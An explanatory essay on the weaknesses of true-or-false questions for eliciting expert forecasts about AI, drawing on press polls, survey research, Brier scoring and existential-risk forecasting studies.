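# True-or-false questions as a way of eliciting experts' forecasts about AI

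## What a true-or-false forecast question is and how it is used for AI

A true-or-false forecast question asks someone to judge a statement about the future, with only "true" or "false" (or "yes" or "no") as possible answers. Journalists, conference hosts and survey-makers use such questions to find out what experts expect from artificial intelligence. The main alternative is a probability forecast, in which the expert says how likely the event is on a scale from 0 to 100%. An expert who thinks a statement is 60% likely and another who thinks it is 95% likely will probably both answer "true", so their answers don't show the difference in their confidence. However, a true-or-false answer is quicker to give and much easier to print.

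In a recent example, the Opinion section of The New York Times asked eight people on 2 February 2026 which of four statements about AI would be true by 2030. One was that US unemployment "will have increased significantly as a result of A.I." The other three, in paraphrase, were that AI would have led to a breakthrough treatment, that it would have played a role in a major global security event, and that most Americans would be using a chatbot every day. *Where is AI headed?*, by Gary Marcus, lists the panel. It included Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of companies' claims about large language models, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, and Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI timelines and risk. The other two were a co-founder of Perplexity, an AI search company, and a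 co-founder of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

Some of the four statements are easier to judge than others. A decent survey could establish how many Americans use a chatbot daily. The unemployment statement requires both a significant rise and a particular cause, and the cause is harder to establish. A reader who commented on Marcus's post thought he had answered "true", and wondered whether he expected the rise to come from AI itself or from the bursting of an AI investment bubble. The comment is weak evidence of how Marcus answered, but the question is fair. Economists could answer "true" because they expect software to replace office workers, or because they expect the software to disappoint and the stock market to crash.

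Researchers used the format on a far larger scale well before the current boom. For Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, 1,896 experts predicted in 2014 whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they had created by 2025. Of these experts, 48% answered yes and 52% answered no. Pew called this a canvassing because the experts had chosen to respond to an invitation and were not a representative sample.

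The 52% who answered "no" included people with different expectations, as their comments show. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft expected technology to keep disrupting jobs while creating more of them. David Clark of MIT doubted that autonomous devices would be "truly autonomous" within 12 years, and Christopher Wilkinson, a retired European Union official, thought most people would not notice these technologies for the foreseeable future. A "yes" could also cover different forecasts. Pew described the 48% who gave that answer as envisioning a future in which machines had displaced significant numbers of workers, but the question concerned only whether more jobs would be lost than created, which could be true by a small or large margin.

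### Two polls of five experts

The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, runs a series in which five experts answer the same yes-or-no question and explain their answers. The series is unusually useful here because readers can compare each expert's yes or no with the explanation.

In 2023 the question was whether AI will ever reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. The Conversation's working definition was the point at which AI "can tackle any intellectual task a human can", and it reported that all five experts said yes. Their answers, which ScienceAlert republished in full, differ a good deal in strength. Seyedali Mirjalili, who works on AI and swarm intelligence, called more general AI "a certainty of the future". The philosopher Paul Formosa thought human-level AI likely, given a long enough timescale. Christina Maher, a computational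 neuroscientist, expected it but "perhaps not anytime soon". The data scientist Dana Rezazadegan said the outcome depended largely on progress in quantum computing.

The experts all answered yes, but their answers also differ in meaning and cover at least three different predictions. Formosa would accept proficiency across enough of the domains that make up human intelligence, and saw no need for the machine to be conscious. Maher included understanding emotion among the things AI still has to learn. Rezazadegan foresaw "something similar to generalised human intelligence" that might not match every aspect of it, which would fall short of The Conversation's definition if "any intellectual task" is read strictly.

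Marcel Scharth, the fifth expert, was the only one to discuss dates. The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a platform where members of the public post probabilities, was then 2032, which Scharth thought too optimistic. He found more plausible a 2022 survey of experts that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059. His view on dates is more informative than his "yes", since he would presumably have answered "no" to human-level AI by 2040. He still counts towards the five out of five because the question contained the word "ever". For the same reason, none of the five can be proved wrong by any particular date.

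Adding a date would have fixed only part of this, because a deadline doesn't show who forecast an event correctly when informed people disagree about whether it has already happened. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four academics at its San Diego campus believe AGI has already arrived. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI systems at the time were "nowhere near" it, according to Fortune (2026).

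The series returned to AI in October 2025 with *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), in which three of the five experts answered no. Experts on both sides worried about what humans would do with AI. Aaron Snoswell answered no because he thinks the real danger is that humans will make poor choices about how to build and deploy AI, while Niusha Shafiabady answered yes partly because more capable models could be misused. Mirjalili, who answered this poll too, said yes but was more worried that humans would use AI to destroy civilisation than that AI would do so by itself. Sarah Vivienne Bentley of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, also thought the threat came from people and answered no, though she allowed that, seen as one more world-changing technology, "perhaps AI does pose an existential threat".

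The fifth expert, the ethicist Simon Coghlan, based his "no" mainly on the limits of the technology. He saw little evidence that a superintelligent AI capable of global devastation was coming soon, though he would not rule out a breakthrough. Snoswell had similar doubts and called current systems "stochastic parrots", whereas Shafiabady thought the leading models were rapidly gaining general-purpose capabilities. Part of the three-to-two split also seems to come from whether a catastrophe that people cause with AI counts as a risk that AI poses, which the question did not specify. Strictly speaking, the question was also about whether a risk exists now. A risk can exist without leading to a catastrophe, so even a century without one would not prove the two "yes" answers wrong.

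### Resolution criteria, probabilities and scores

Neither poll had resolution criteria, the rules that a question-writer sets in advance for judging whether a statement came true. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* contrasts "Will the US decline as a world power?", which has no agreed test, with whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050, which anyone can check by looking up the ranking. The guidelines recommend the clairvoyance test, credited to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a genuine clairvoyant looking into the future could say definitively whether the event had happened. One of Metaculus' examples of a question that has trouble passing is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply. The 2023 AGI question would also have trouble passing, and so, probably,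 would the Times's statement on unemployment.

Resolution criteria matter whether the expert answers true or false or gives a probability. A familiar example of a probability forecast comes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, as Snoswell and colleagues report. On Metaculus, a forecaster answers a yes-or-no question by moving a slider to a single number between 0.1% and 99.9%, so nobody there can claim certainty.

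Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at that level if about seventy of them happen. Calibration is valuable, but it doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events are more likely than others. Someone who knows only that half the events on a list will happen can give each one 50% and be perfectly calibrated.

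A measure that also rewards telling the events apart is the Brier score, which goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and wrote that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because meteorologists could not agree on a scale of goodness. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the version now usual for yes-or-no events:

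b = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, written as a number between 0 and 1, and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The final score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, score 0.086 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares human and AI forecasters. That score is adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

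Suppose an expert in 2026 answered "true" to the statement about daily chatbot use, and by 2030 most Americans do use a chatbot every day. The expert was right, but it is impossible to say whether the expert was well calibrated. The same would be true if the expert had been wrong. Calibration compares a stated probability with a frequency. The expert stated no probability, and a single event has no frequency because it either happens or doesn't.

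A single outcome cannot show whether a forecaster who said 70% is well calibrated, but a long run of such forecasts can. With true-or-false questions, even a long run is not enough. An expert who gets eighty out of a hundred right has a hit rate of 80%, which is worth knowing, but there is no stated confidence to compare it with. The expert may have felt sure of all hundred answers, or may have thought most of the questions were close to a coin toss. Each expert has an answer threshold, the probability above which he or she says "true", and the answer does not show what it is.

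Kučinskas and colleagues describe an imaginary forecaster who is always right but barely informative. The forecaster gives 51% to every event that goes on to happen and 49% to every event that does not. Converting these forecasts to true-or-false answers, with the threshold at 50%, produces a perfect record. But the forecaster's Brier score is about 0.24, barely better than the score for saying 50% every time.

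Reading "true" as 100% and "false" as 0% penalizes experts for certainty they may not feel and have no way to disclaim. Under squared-error scoring, where lower is better, a right answer then scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1. Suppose an expert thinks each of a set of statements is 70% likely, answers "true" to all of them, and 70% turn out to be true. The average score is 0.30, because three in ten answers are wrong. If the expert had been able to answer "70%", the average would have been 0.21 (seven in ten answers would score 0.09 and three in ten would score 0.49).

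### Why people use it anyway

True-or-false questions are attractive because they are quick. A busy person can answer four in a minute or two, and an editor can collect eight sets of answers without explaining what a probability scale is for. *What Artificial Intelligence Might Bring* (2026), in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, described the Times feature as "short takes" and offered its own readers essays by 11 scholars "for a deeper dive". That is a reasonable description of how the format gives up depth for speed. But press polls are quick partly because their makers skip the work of making each statement precise enough to judge later. Metaculus expects its question-writers to do this work by defining their terms, thinking through edge cases and naming a fallback in case a data source disappears. A true-or-false statement needs the same preparation if anyone means to check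 whether the forecasts were right.

The format also commits experts to claims that can publicly turn out to be wrong, such as "true by 2030". When they talk freely about AI, they tend to use phrases such as "any time soon", which no outcome can contradict. A single probability is similarly hard to refute, because whether or not AI has killed everyone by the 2050s, the outcome won't disprove Hinton's 10–20%. Panellists seem to enjoy being tested this way. Marcus wrote that it would be "fun to see" whether Toner is right about one of her projections for the next five years.

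The answers are also easy to report. "Five out of five said yes" fits in a headline, but the headline can then be repeated without the experts' explanations. When other outlets picked up the 2025 poll on existential risk, Startup Daily's *We asked 5 experts if AI is an existential risk* (2025) added that "60% said no", which meant three people. The New Zealand site Interest.co.nz ran the same article, by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, under the headline *Two out of five experts say artificial intelligence will kill us all*. Neither of the two had said that. Shafiabady wrote that a catastrophe was not inevitable, and supported her "yes" with surveys in which machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of about 5% to an extinction-level outcome this century. Someone who held that 5% could honestly answer "yes" to The Conversation's question and "false" to the statement in the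 headline.

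## What one expert's "true" or "false" tells you

A single "true" or "false" is hard to interpret without some idea of how likely the expert must think a statement is before answering "true". For an expert who is trying to forecast, that threshold depends largely on whether he or she would rather avoid a wrong "true" or a wrong "false".

Call the expert's probability p. Suppose that a wrong "true" would cost the expert a, and a wrong "false" would cost b. The costs might be embarrassment or lost credibility, and only their ratio matters. A "true" is wrong if the event doesn't happen, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering "true" is (1 − p)a. A "false" is wrong if the event does happen, so its expected cost is pb. The expert does better to say "true" when

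(1 − p)a < pb

Solving for p gives p > a/(a + b), so the threshold is

t = a/(a + b)

The probability above which an expert should answer "true" is 50% only if wrongly answering "true" and wrongly answering "false" are equally bad. The economist Charles Manski assumes they are in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (1989), where he works out the most that a yes-or-no answer could reveal. Even under that assumption, a "yes" shows only that the expert's probability is somewhere from 50 to 100%.

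Two experts who give an event the same probability can publish opposite answers because they differ on which mistake is worse, and they would then seem to disagree about AI. Suppose both think there is a 40% chance that AI will have played a role in a major global security event by 2030. The first fears being mocked for hype and minds a wrong "true" three times as much as a wrong "false" (a = 3, b = 1), which puts the threshold at 75%. "True" has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and "false" has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so this expert says "false". The second fears having missed a danger and minds a wrong "false" three times as much as a wrong "true" (a = 1, b = 3), which puts the threshold at 25%. The expected loss is now 0.6 for "true" and 1.2 for "false", so this expert says "true".

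The expert who thinks the event less likely can even be the one who answers "true". If the expert who fears mockery thought the event 70% likely and the one who fears missing a danger thought it 30% likely, the first would still answer "false" and the second "true". A reader who knows only that an expert's threshold is between 25% and 75% can rule out probabilities below 25% if the answer is "true" and above 75% if it is "false", but nothing more.

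The same expert may also have different thresholds for different statements. They may answer "true" at a lower probability for a security threat than for a medical breakthrough, because wrongly dismissing the threat could look negligent, while wrongly dismissing the breakthrough might just look gloomy. The threshold also depends on how the expert reads the question. Manski allows that people may reasonably read "expect", "intend" and "is likely" differently, and someone who takes "do you think this will be true?" to mean "are you confident of it?" will have a high threshold even if they aren't afraid of being wrong.

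### What a "no" can hide

Research on car buying provides good evidence that people say "no" to things they think might well happen. The economist F. Thomas Juster suspected that statements about buying intentions were "probability statements in disguise". *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (Juster, 1966) tested this by comparing two ways of questioning the same households.

In July 1964 the US Census Bureau asked households in a regular survey about their intentions to buy a car. Interviewers then went back to about 800 of them, chosen at random, usually within days, and asked about the prospects that someone in the family would buy one in the next 6, 12 and 24 months. Households answered on a scale from 0 ("no chance, almost no chance") to 10 ("certain, practically certain"). In late January 1965 the interviewers returned to find out who had bought a car.

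The households in the analysis bought 67 cars, and 32 of those went to the 300 households that had said they didn't intend to buy. These 300 had all given the same "no", but their answers on the probability scale divided them into two groups that bought at quite different rates. The 180 households that had answered 0 for all three periods bought 8 cars, a rate of about 4%. The other 120, which had given at least one answer above 0, bought 24, a rate of 20%.

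Even households that had said they would "definitely" buy within six months put the chance at only 66% on average, and those that had said they would "probably" buy put it at 48%. Only half of the two groups combined bought, though a strike that autumn had made new cars scarce. Of the 391 households with no plan to buy within six months, 20 rated their chance of buying in that period at 5 or higher. Juster concluded that households differed a great deal in how likely a purchase had to be before they would say "yes". Some of the variation was an artefact, because the two interviews took place at different times and sometimes with different family members, but he judged much of it to be real.

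For cars, the probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in purchases as the stated intentions did, and once Juster had accounted for the probabilities, the intentions added nothing. Every household that had answered "don't know" about its intentions gave a probability. The method worked less well for household appliances, where intentions still helped to predict purchases. The car probabilities were also too low on average. They implied that 12% of households would buy within six months, but 17% did, despite the strike.

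A family has more control over whether it buys a car than an expert has over AI. But people's uncertainty about their own plans is enough to make a "no" unreliable, and an expert forecasting several years ahead has at least as much to be uncertain about. Manski gives further examples from people's own lives. Of 2,546 young men who said in 1973 that they did not expect to be working a year later, 42% were working. Of women who said in 1970 that they intended to have no more children, 12% had another within five years. Manski notes that his analysis also covers economists' predictions of whether unemployment will rise or fall.

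These figures are consistent with people giving their best guess with a threshold of 50%, but others are not. For example, only about 15% of the young people who expected to be taking vocational courses a year later were doing so. Either many of them had a threshold far below 50%, or they badly misjudged their chances, or they weren't really forecasting. Manski deliberately offers no explanation.

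### Overconfidence and the tendency to agree

So far p has been the probability the expert holds, but that probability may be unjustified. Psychologists have studied this mostly by asking people general-knowledge questions and then asking how likely their answers are to be right. Summarizing such studies, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported that people are rather poorly calibrated and that their main systematic error is overconfidence. People tended to be right more often when they were more confident, but not as often as they thought.

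Those results don't apply directly to forecasts. Ronis and Yates (1987), in *Components of probability judgment accuracy*, had people give probabilities both for general-knowledge items and for the results of basketball games. They picked the right answer more often on general knowledge, yet they were also more overconfident about it. People who were surer of their general knowledge also tended to be surer about basketball, so an expert's certainty about AI may just reflect a general tendency to sound certain. However, the basketball results may make AI forecasters look better than they are, because a fan finds out within hours who won, while a panellist asked about 2030 has to wait years.

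Overconfidence changes a true-or-false answer only when it moves the expert's probability across the threshold for saying "true". Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 65%, but the expert feels 80% sure. If the threshold is 50%, the expert would say "true" even without the overconfidence, but if it is 75%, the expert says "true" only because of it. The answer is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it whether overconfidence made a difference.

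Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, threatens the format more directly. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2023) asked thousands of people in the United States and China 53 questions about rumours, conspiracies and political facts. Each person saw, at random, either the original version of a question or one that reversed its meaning. Without the bias, about the same share of people should have appeared to hold the belief in both versions. For 52 of the 53 questions, the share was higher when holding the belief meant agreeing with the statement. For example, 64% of people who saw the original version of one question appeared to believe that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server in October 2016, compared with 22% of those who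 saw the reversed version.

Some of the reversed questions were not exact opposites of the originals, but the pattern held for the 35 that were. It persisted when people were paid for correct answers and when they gave probabilities, so asking for a number doesn't eliminate it. The effect of question form is an old finding. In 1974, the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, tested a statement about women in politics by asking some respondents to choose between two balanced alternatives instead of agreeing or disagreeing. The form affected the answers, and *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that it generally still did in 1982.

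AI experts are probably less prone to acquiescence than the public, because Hill and Roberts found more of it among people with less education and weaker numerical skills. But they also cite the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser for one explanation, that people agree when they don't know how to respond. A historian on an AI panel may not know how to respond to a statement about curing a disease. People may also give an arbitrary answer to avoid looking uninformed when an interviewer treats them as if they ought to have a view, according to *The causes of no opinion responses to attitude measures in surveys* (2002). A panel of "leading thinkers" puts its members under that pressure. Hill and Roberts also found more acquiescence among people with strong political views, on the left as well as the right, so committed experts may not be immune.

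The experiments were about things that were already true or false, so they don't show how large the effect is for forecasts. Its direction is easier to guess, because in all four of the Times's statements about 2030, "true" meant that AI would have had a large impact or that most Americans would be using it daily. A panellist inclined to agree would therefore have seemed to expect AI to matter a great deal.

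### Answers that are not forecasts

Some answers have little to do with how likely the event is. An expert may say "true" to show which side he or she is on. The threshold model can accommodate this with one more cost. Suppose that saying "false" costs the expert c whatever happens later, because colleagues who worry about AI would take it as a betrayal. The expected cost of "false" becomes pb + c, and the threshold falls to

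t = (a − c)/(a + b)

If a and b are both 1 and c is 0.5, the threshold drops from 50% to 25%. If c is 1, the threshold is zero, and the expert will say "true" to anything that has any chance of happening. Someone who knew the expert's allies could then have predicted the answer without asking. Political pollsters have long had this problem with party supporters, and Hill and Roberts list "partisan cheerleading" among the known distortions of surveys. It is much less clear how common this is among AI experts.

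An expert's answer can also reflect an objection to the question. In *Where Is A.I. Taking Us?* (2026), the New York Times asked its panel how likely AGI was within 10 years, describing AGI as AI comparable to human intelligence. Harari called that definition "meaningless" and compared it to defining airplanes as "able to fly like birds". He expected AI by 2035 to be far superior to humans in some ways and much inferior in others. The Times let him explain this in his own words. If he had had to choose between true and false, he might well have said "false", and readers would have taken him for a sceptic about AI's abilities.

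An expert's "true" may also express a hope. Juster pointed out that some people who "definitely plan" to buy a car mean that they will buy one if everything works out, which it probably won't. Founders of AI companies have an obvious reason to talk the same way. When the Times asked each panellist for their biggest bet about AI in five years, Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity replied that people want highly personal AI assistants, that "we build those", and that the company would fight for users' right to have them privately and securely. He was stating the company's purpose, and no event in 2031 could show his answer to be a bad forecast. If he had answered "true" to a statement that most people would have such an assistant by then, it would have been hard to tell whether he was predicting it or promising to work on it.

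### Follow-up questions

A few follow-up questions can usually establish what an expert meant by an answer. It makes sense to ask first how the expert read the statement, since a probability is of little use if nobody knows what event it refers to. Asking "What would you have to see in 2030 to agree that this had come true?" lets someone like Harari object to the definition and then say what he does expect.

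The next question is how likely the expert thinks that outcome is, from 0 to 100%, and its wording needs some care. Juster describes an earlier survey of 97 households that used a card headed "Plan-o-meter", on which 10 meant certain, 5 meant fifty-fifty and 0 meant "no plans at all". The answers bunched at the three labelled points and were about as informative as answers to an ordinary question about intentions. He thought the problem was that the card asked about plans rather than chances. A trial in Detroit did ask about chances, but too many people chose the midpoint, the only point with a number in its description ("50-50"). The bunching at the midpoint disappeared in the 1964 survey, which put odds next to every point.

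Once the expert has given a probability, an interviewer can learn more by asking how far it would have to move to change the answer. An expert who said "true" at 40%, but would have switched to "false" at 25%, has revealed their threshold. One who can't imagine any probability that would change the answer was probably not forecasting, and may have been expressing loyalty or a hope. The interviewer can tell whether it was a hope by asking what could prevent the event and how likely that is. A founder who says "true" and then lists four things that all have to go right, each with no better than an even chance, has described something quite unlikely.

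The simplest remedy for the tendency to agree is to put both possibilities in the question, as in "Which is more likely, that AI will have led to a breakthrough treatment by 2030 or that it won't have?" The American National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys of voters, uses a similar approach for contested facts. Respondents choose which of two opposing statements is more likely to be true, then say how confident they are. Hill and Roberts think this probably works better than the usual formats, although they found that answers to the confidence question may still need correcting for the bias.

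If an expert won't give a number, the interviewer can repeat the question with a different date. Marcus told the Times that there was "no way" AGI would arrive by the end of 2027, and that it "most likely" would not by the end of 2032. Two answers of "false" would have hidden that difference, but a third question, about 2045 for example, might have shown when his answer would change to "true". A person who gives the same answer for next year and for the end of the century may be certain, but is more likely to be answering a different question from the one asked.

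## When to ask true or false and when to ask for a probability

Which format to use depends on what the answers are for. True-or-false answers are enough for an editor who wants to show readers which way eight people lean. Someone deciding how much to spend on protection against an AI disaster usually needs a probability, because the right amount depends on how likely the disaster is.

### How much accuracy a two-way answer loses

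In the earlier example, an expert who was rightly 70% sure averaged a Brier score of 0.21 with probabilities and 0.30 with "true" read as 100%. The gap varies with the expert's probability and with the number that a reader puts in place of the word "true". Call the expert's probability p, and suppose it is well founded, so that events like this one do happen with frequency p. If the reader turns the answer into the number r, the expected score is

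p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (p − r)²

The term p(1 − p) is the score the expert's own probability would get on average, and (p − r)² is the penalty for reporting r instead. With p at 70% and r at 100%, the penalty is 0.09. It rises to about 0.20 for an expert who is only 55% sure and falls to 0.0025 for one who is 95% sure.

A reader could instead take "true" to mean 75%, the midpoint between 50% and 100%. That is nearly perfect for the expert at 70% but poor for an expert at 99%, whose expected score rises from about 0.01 to about 0.07. No single reading of "true" suits both experts, and the reader doesn't know which one answered.

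Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy real forecasts lose when they are rounded. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a team in a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

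With two bins, every forecast above 50% became 75% and every forecast below 50% became 25%. Friedman and his co-authors chose two bins to represent phrases such as "we judge", which intelligence analysts use for statements they think are probably true. If an expert answers "true" whenever they think a statement is more than 50% likely, their "true" is as informative as "we judge". The table shows the average percentage by which scores worsened.

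| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| People working alone, without training | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Teams with an hour's training | 48.6% | 17.8% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% |

Rounding reduced accuracy more for better forecasters. The 562% figure is less dramatic than it looks, because superforecasters had such low scores (lower is better) that even a small increase is proportionally large. A forecast of 98% for an event that happens scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 75% raises the score to 0.0625, which is over 150 times as much but still good. The median loss was 142% for superforecasters and 22% for all forecasters. Even so, a poll that allows only two answers discards the most information from the people whose forecasts are most useful.

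Real true-or-false answers probably lose more than this. The two-bin test assumes that everyone switches from "false" to "true" at exactly 50%, but experts' thresholds differ and readers don't know them. However, the tournament forecasters were predicting only 76 days ahead on average. The advantage of precise numbers held up across the time horizons in the data, but none of those horizons was several years long, as is usual for questions about AI. Experts may know so little about 2035 that the difference between a 60% and a 70% forecast means nothing.

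An asker who can't get percentages can still offer more than two answers. Three options removed more than half of the average loss from offering only two, and seven removed nearly all of it, except for superforecasters.

### Unlikely but grave events

The loss matters most when an event is improbable but would be terrible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023 and published it in full two years later. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of those asked gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause something as bad as human extinction.

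Suppose the survey had offered the statement "Advanced AI will lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction" and accepted only "true" or "false". A researcher who thinks the chance is 10% would say "true" only if a wrong "false" seemed at least nine times as bad as a wrong "true". Most researchers who think so would presumably say "false", and so would those who think the idea is absurd. A newspaper could then accurately report that few AI researchers expect a catastrophe, and its readers wouldn't learn that about 40% see at least a 10% chance of one.

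A hopeful answer to a true-or-false question can leave out the chance an expert gives to a bad outcome. In the same survey, 68% of the researchers thought that good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans at every task were more likely than bad ones. They would probably have answered "true" to a statement that such AI will be good for humanity. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

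True-or-false answers can also hide disagreement between groups. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of various disasters. Ezra Karger, who led the work, said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the AI specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The estimates differ by a factor of about eight, but someone who held either one would almost certainly answer "false".

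Whether a difference of this kind matters depends on the decision. Suppose an electricity company could spend $5 million on manual controls that would keep its grid running if an AI-assisted attack disabled its software. Without the controls, an attack would cost the company $100 million. With them, it would cost nothing. If C is the cost of protection, L is the loss that it prevents and p is the probability of an attack, the company should buy the controls when

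pL > C, or p > C/L

Here C/L is 5%. One expert thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack in the period the controls would cover, which makes the expected loss $10 million, twice the price of the controls. A second expert thinks the chance is 1%, which makes the expected loss $1 million, so the controls aren't worth buying. Both say "false" when asked whether the attack will happen. If the 10% estimate is right and the company does nothing because they said "false", it will be $5 million worse off on average than if it had bought the controls.

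The company may need an even more exact probability if the controls aren't perfect. If they would prevent only 40% of the damage, they are worth buying only if the chance of an attack is above 12.5%, so the expert forecast of 10% is a good reason not to buy them.

A company that knows its break-even point can still use a yes-or-no question if it asks about the probability, for example "Is the chance of such an attack above 5%?" The answer is all the company needs for this decision, but it is less useful to anyone else, because a hospital or a government would have different costs and a different break-even point. A published poll has readers of all these kinds, and each can compare a probability with their own break-even point.

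Even a probability leaves out how bad the event would be. An attack that the company counts as having happened might cost $100 million or $10 billion. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) cites a warning by Tetlock and colleagues that a binary question about such risks "masks exponentially escalating tail risks". The usual remedy is to ask about several levels of severity. The tournament had separate questions on extinction and on a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The specialists' figure for a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2%.

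The same 2022 paper points out that a forecast of low risk can lead people to act as though there were no risk, and so take more chances. A printed "false" seems more likely to have that effect than "3%", because it sounds like an assurance that the event won't happen.

### The case for true or false

Good probability forecasts take a lot of experts' time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most thorough attempts to collect them. The panel, known as LEAP, sends monthly surveys to 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and their written explanations averaged 92 words. Answering "true" or "false" to a single statement takes a few seconds.

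LEAP learns a lot from the time experts spend on its questions. For many quantities, it asks for a middle estimate, a low estimate that the expert thinks has a 25% chance of being too high, and a high estimate that the expert thinks has a 25% chance of being too low. The median middle estimate for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 was 18%, and the median low estimate was 9%. If LEAP had instead asked whether the share would be above 9%, a large majority would probably have answered "true", and LEAP would have learned little about whether they expected 10% or 40%.

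But comparing 44 minutes with a few seconds exaggerates how much longer it takes to ask for a probability, because the LEAP experts were answering several questions, reading definitions and explaining their answers. A journalist who has already asked someone to consider a statement could ask "How likely is it, from 0 to 100%?" and add perhaps ten seconds to the conversation. Both formats also need careful definitions, which take time to write. Karger said his team spent probably six months defining what its questions about existential risk meant.

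Even when the asker wants considered forecasts, the time they take can drive experts away. One participant in the existential-risk tournament recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion left the two groups largely where they had started. If a short poll would reach people who would never join a tournament, their rough answers may be more useful than the careful answers of those who remain.

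Some experts are also unused to giving probabilities. A historian may say 50% to mean "I have no idea", while an engineer may mean that the two outcomes are equally likely. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared ways of collecting probabilities in a survey about health. People who marked a point on a line from 0 to 100% gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% than people who wrote in a number, and the difference was greatest among those with weak numerical skills. However, the answers were related to people's actual health and behaviour with every method, so if experts are unused to probabilities, it makes sense to try presenting the scale better before abandoning it.

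In the tournament data, Friedman and colleagues found that education and numeracy did little to explain who benefited from using precise numbers. Skill, effort and training mattered more. Even the forecasts of untrained people who worked alone were 15% worse, on average, when the researchers reduced them to two bins.

Another argument for true-or-false questions is that numbers suggest knowledge that nobody has. According to a leading textbook on intelligence, nothing separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and the analyst is still relying on gut feeling. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* that people often defend vague assessments by arguing that precise ones could bias analysts or decision makers, but that researchers had rarely tested this.

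The worry about false precision deserves some weight for AI, where a figure such as 37% would suggest a model or a body of data that the expert doesn't have. But forecasters rarely give such precise figures. About three-quarters of the forecasts in the tournament were multiples of five, so most people were choosing a sensible level of detail themselves. Barbara Mellers, a psychologist who worked on the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that false precision can be a real concern, but that using words or too few categories made geopolitical forecasts less accurate. Answering "true" is also less modest than answering "70%", because it leaves out the expert's fair chance of being wrong.

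Avoiding numbers can also cause serious misunderstandings. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles would topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The officer who drafted the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. According to Friedman and his co-authors, the officer later blamed the vague wording for the blunder. A true-or-false question would at least have prevented this particular mistake, because the chiefs would probably have answered "false" to a statement that the plan would succeed.

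The best thing about true-or-false questions is that they make people choose a side. LEAP asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved when LEAP asked. The median expert said 60%, while a quarter of the experts said less than 30%. If an event like this happens, an expert who answered "false" was wrong, but one who gave it a 25% chance can fairly reply that things with a 25% chance often happen.

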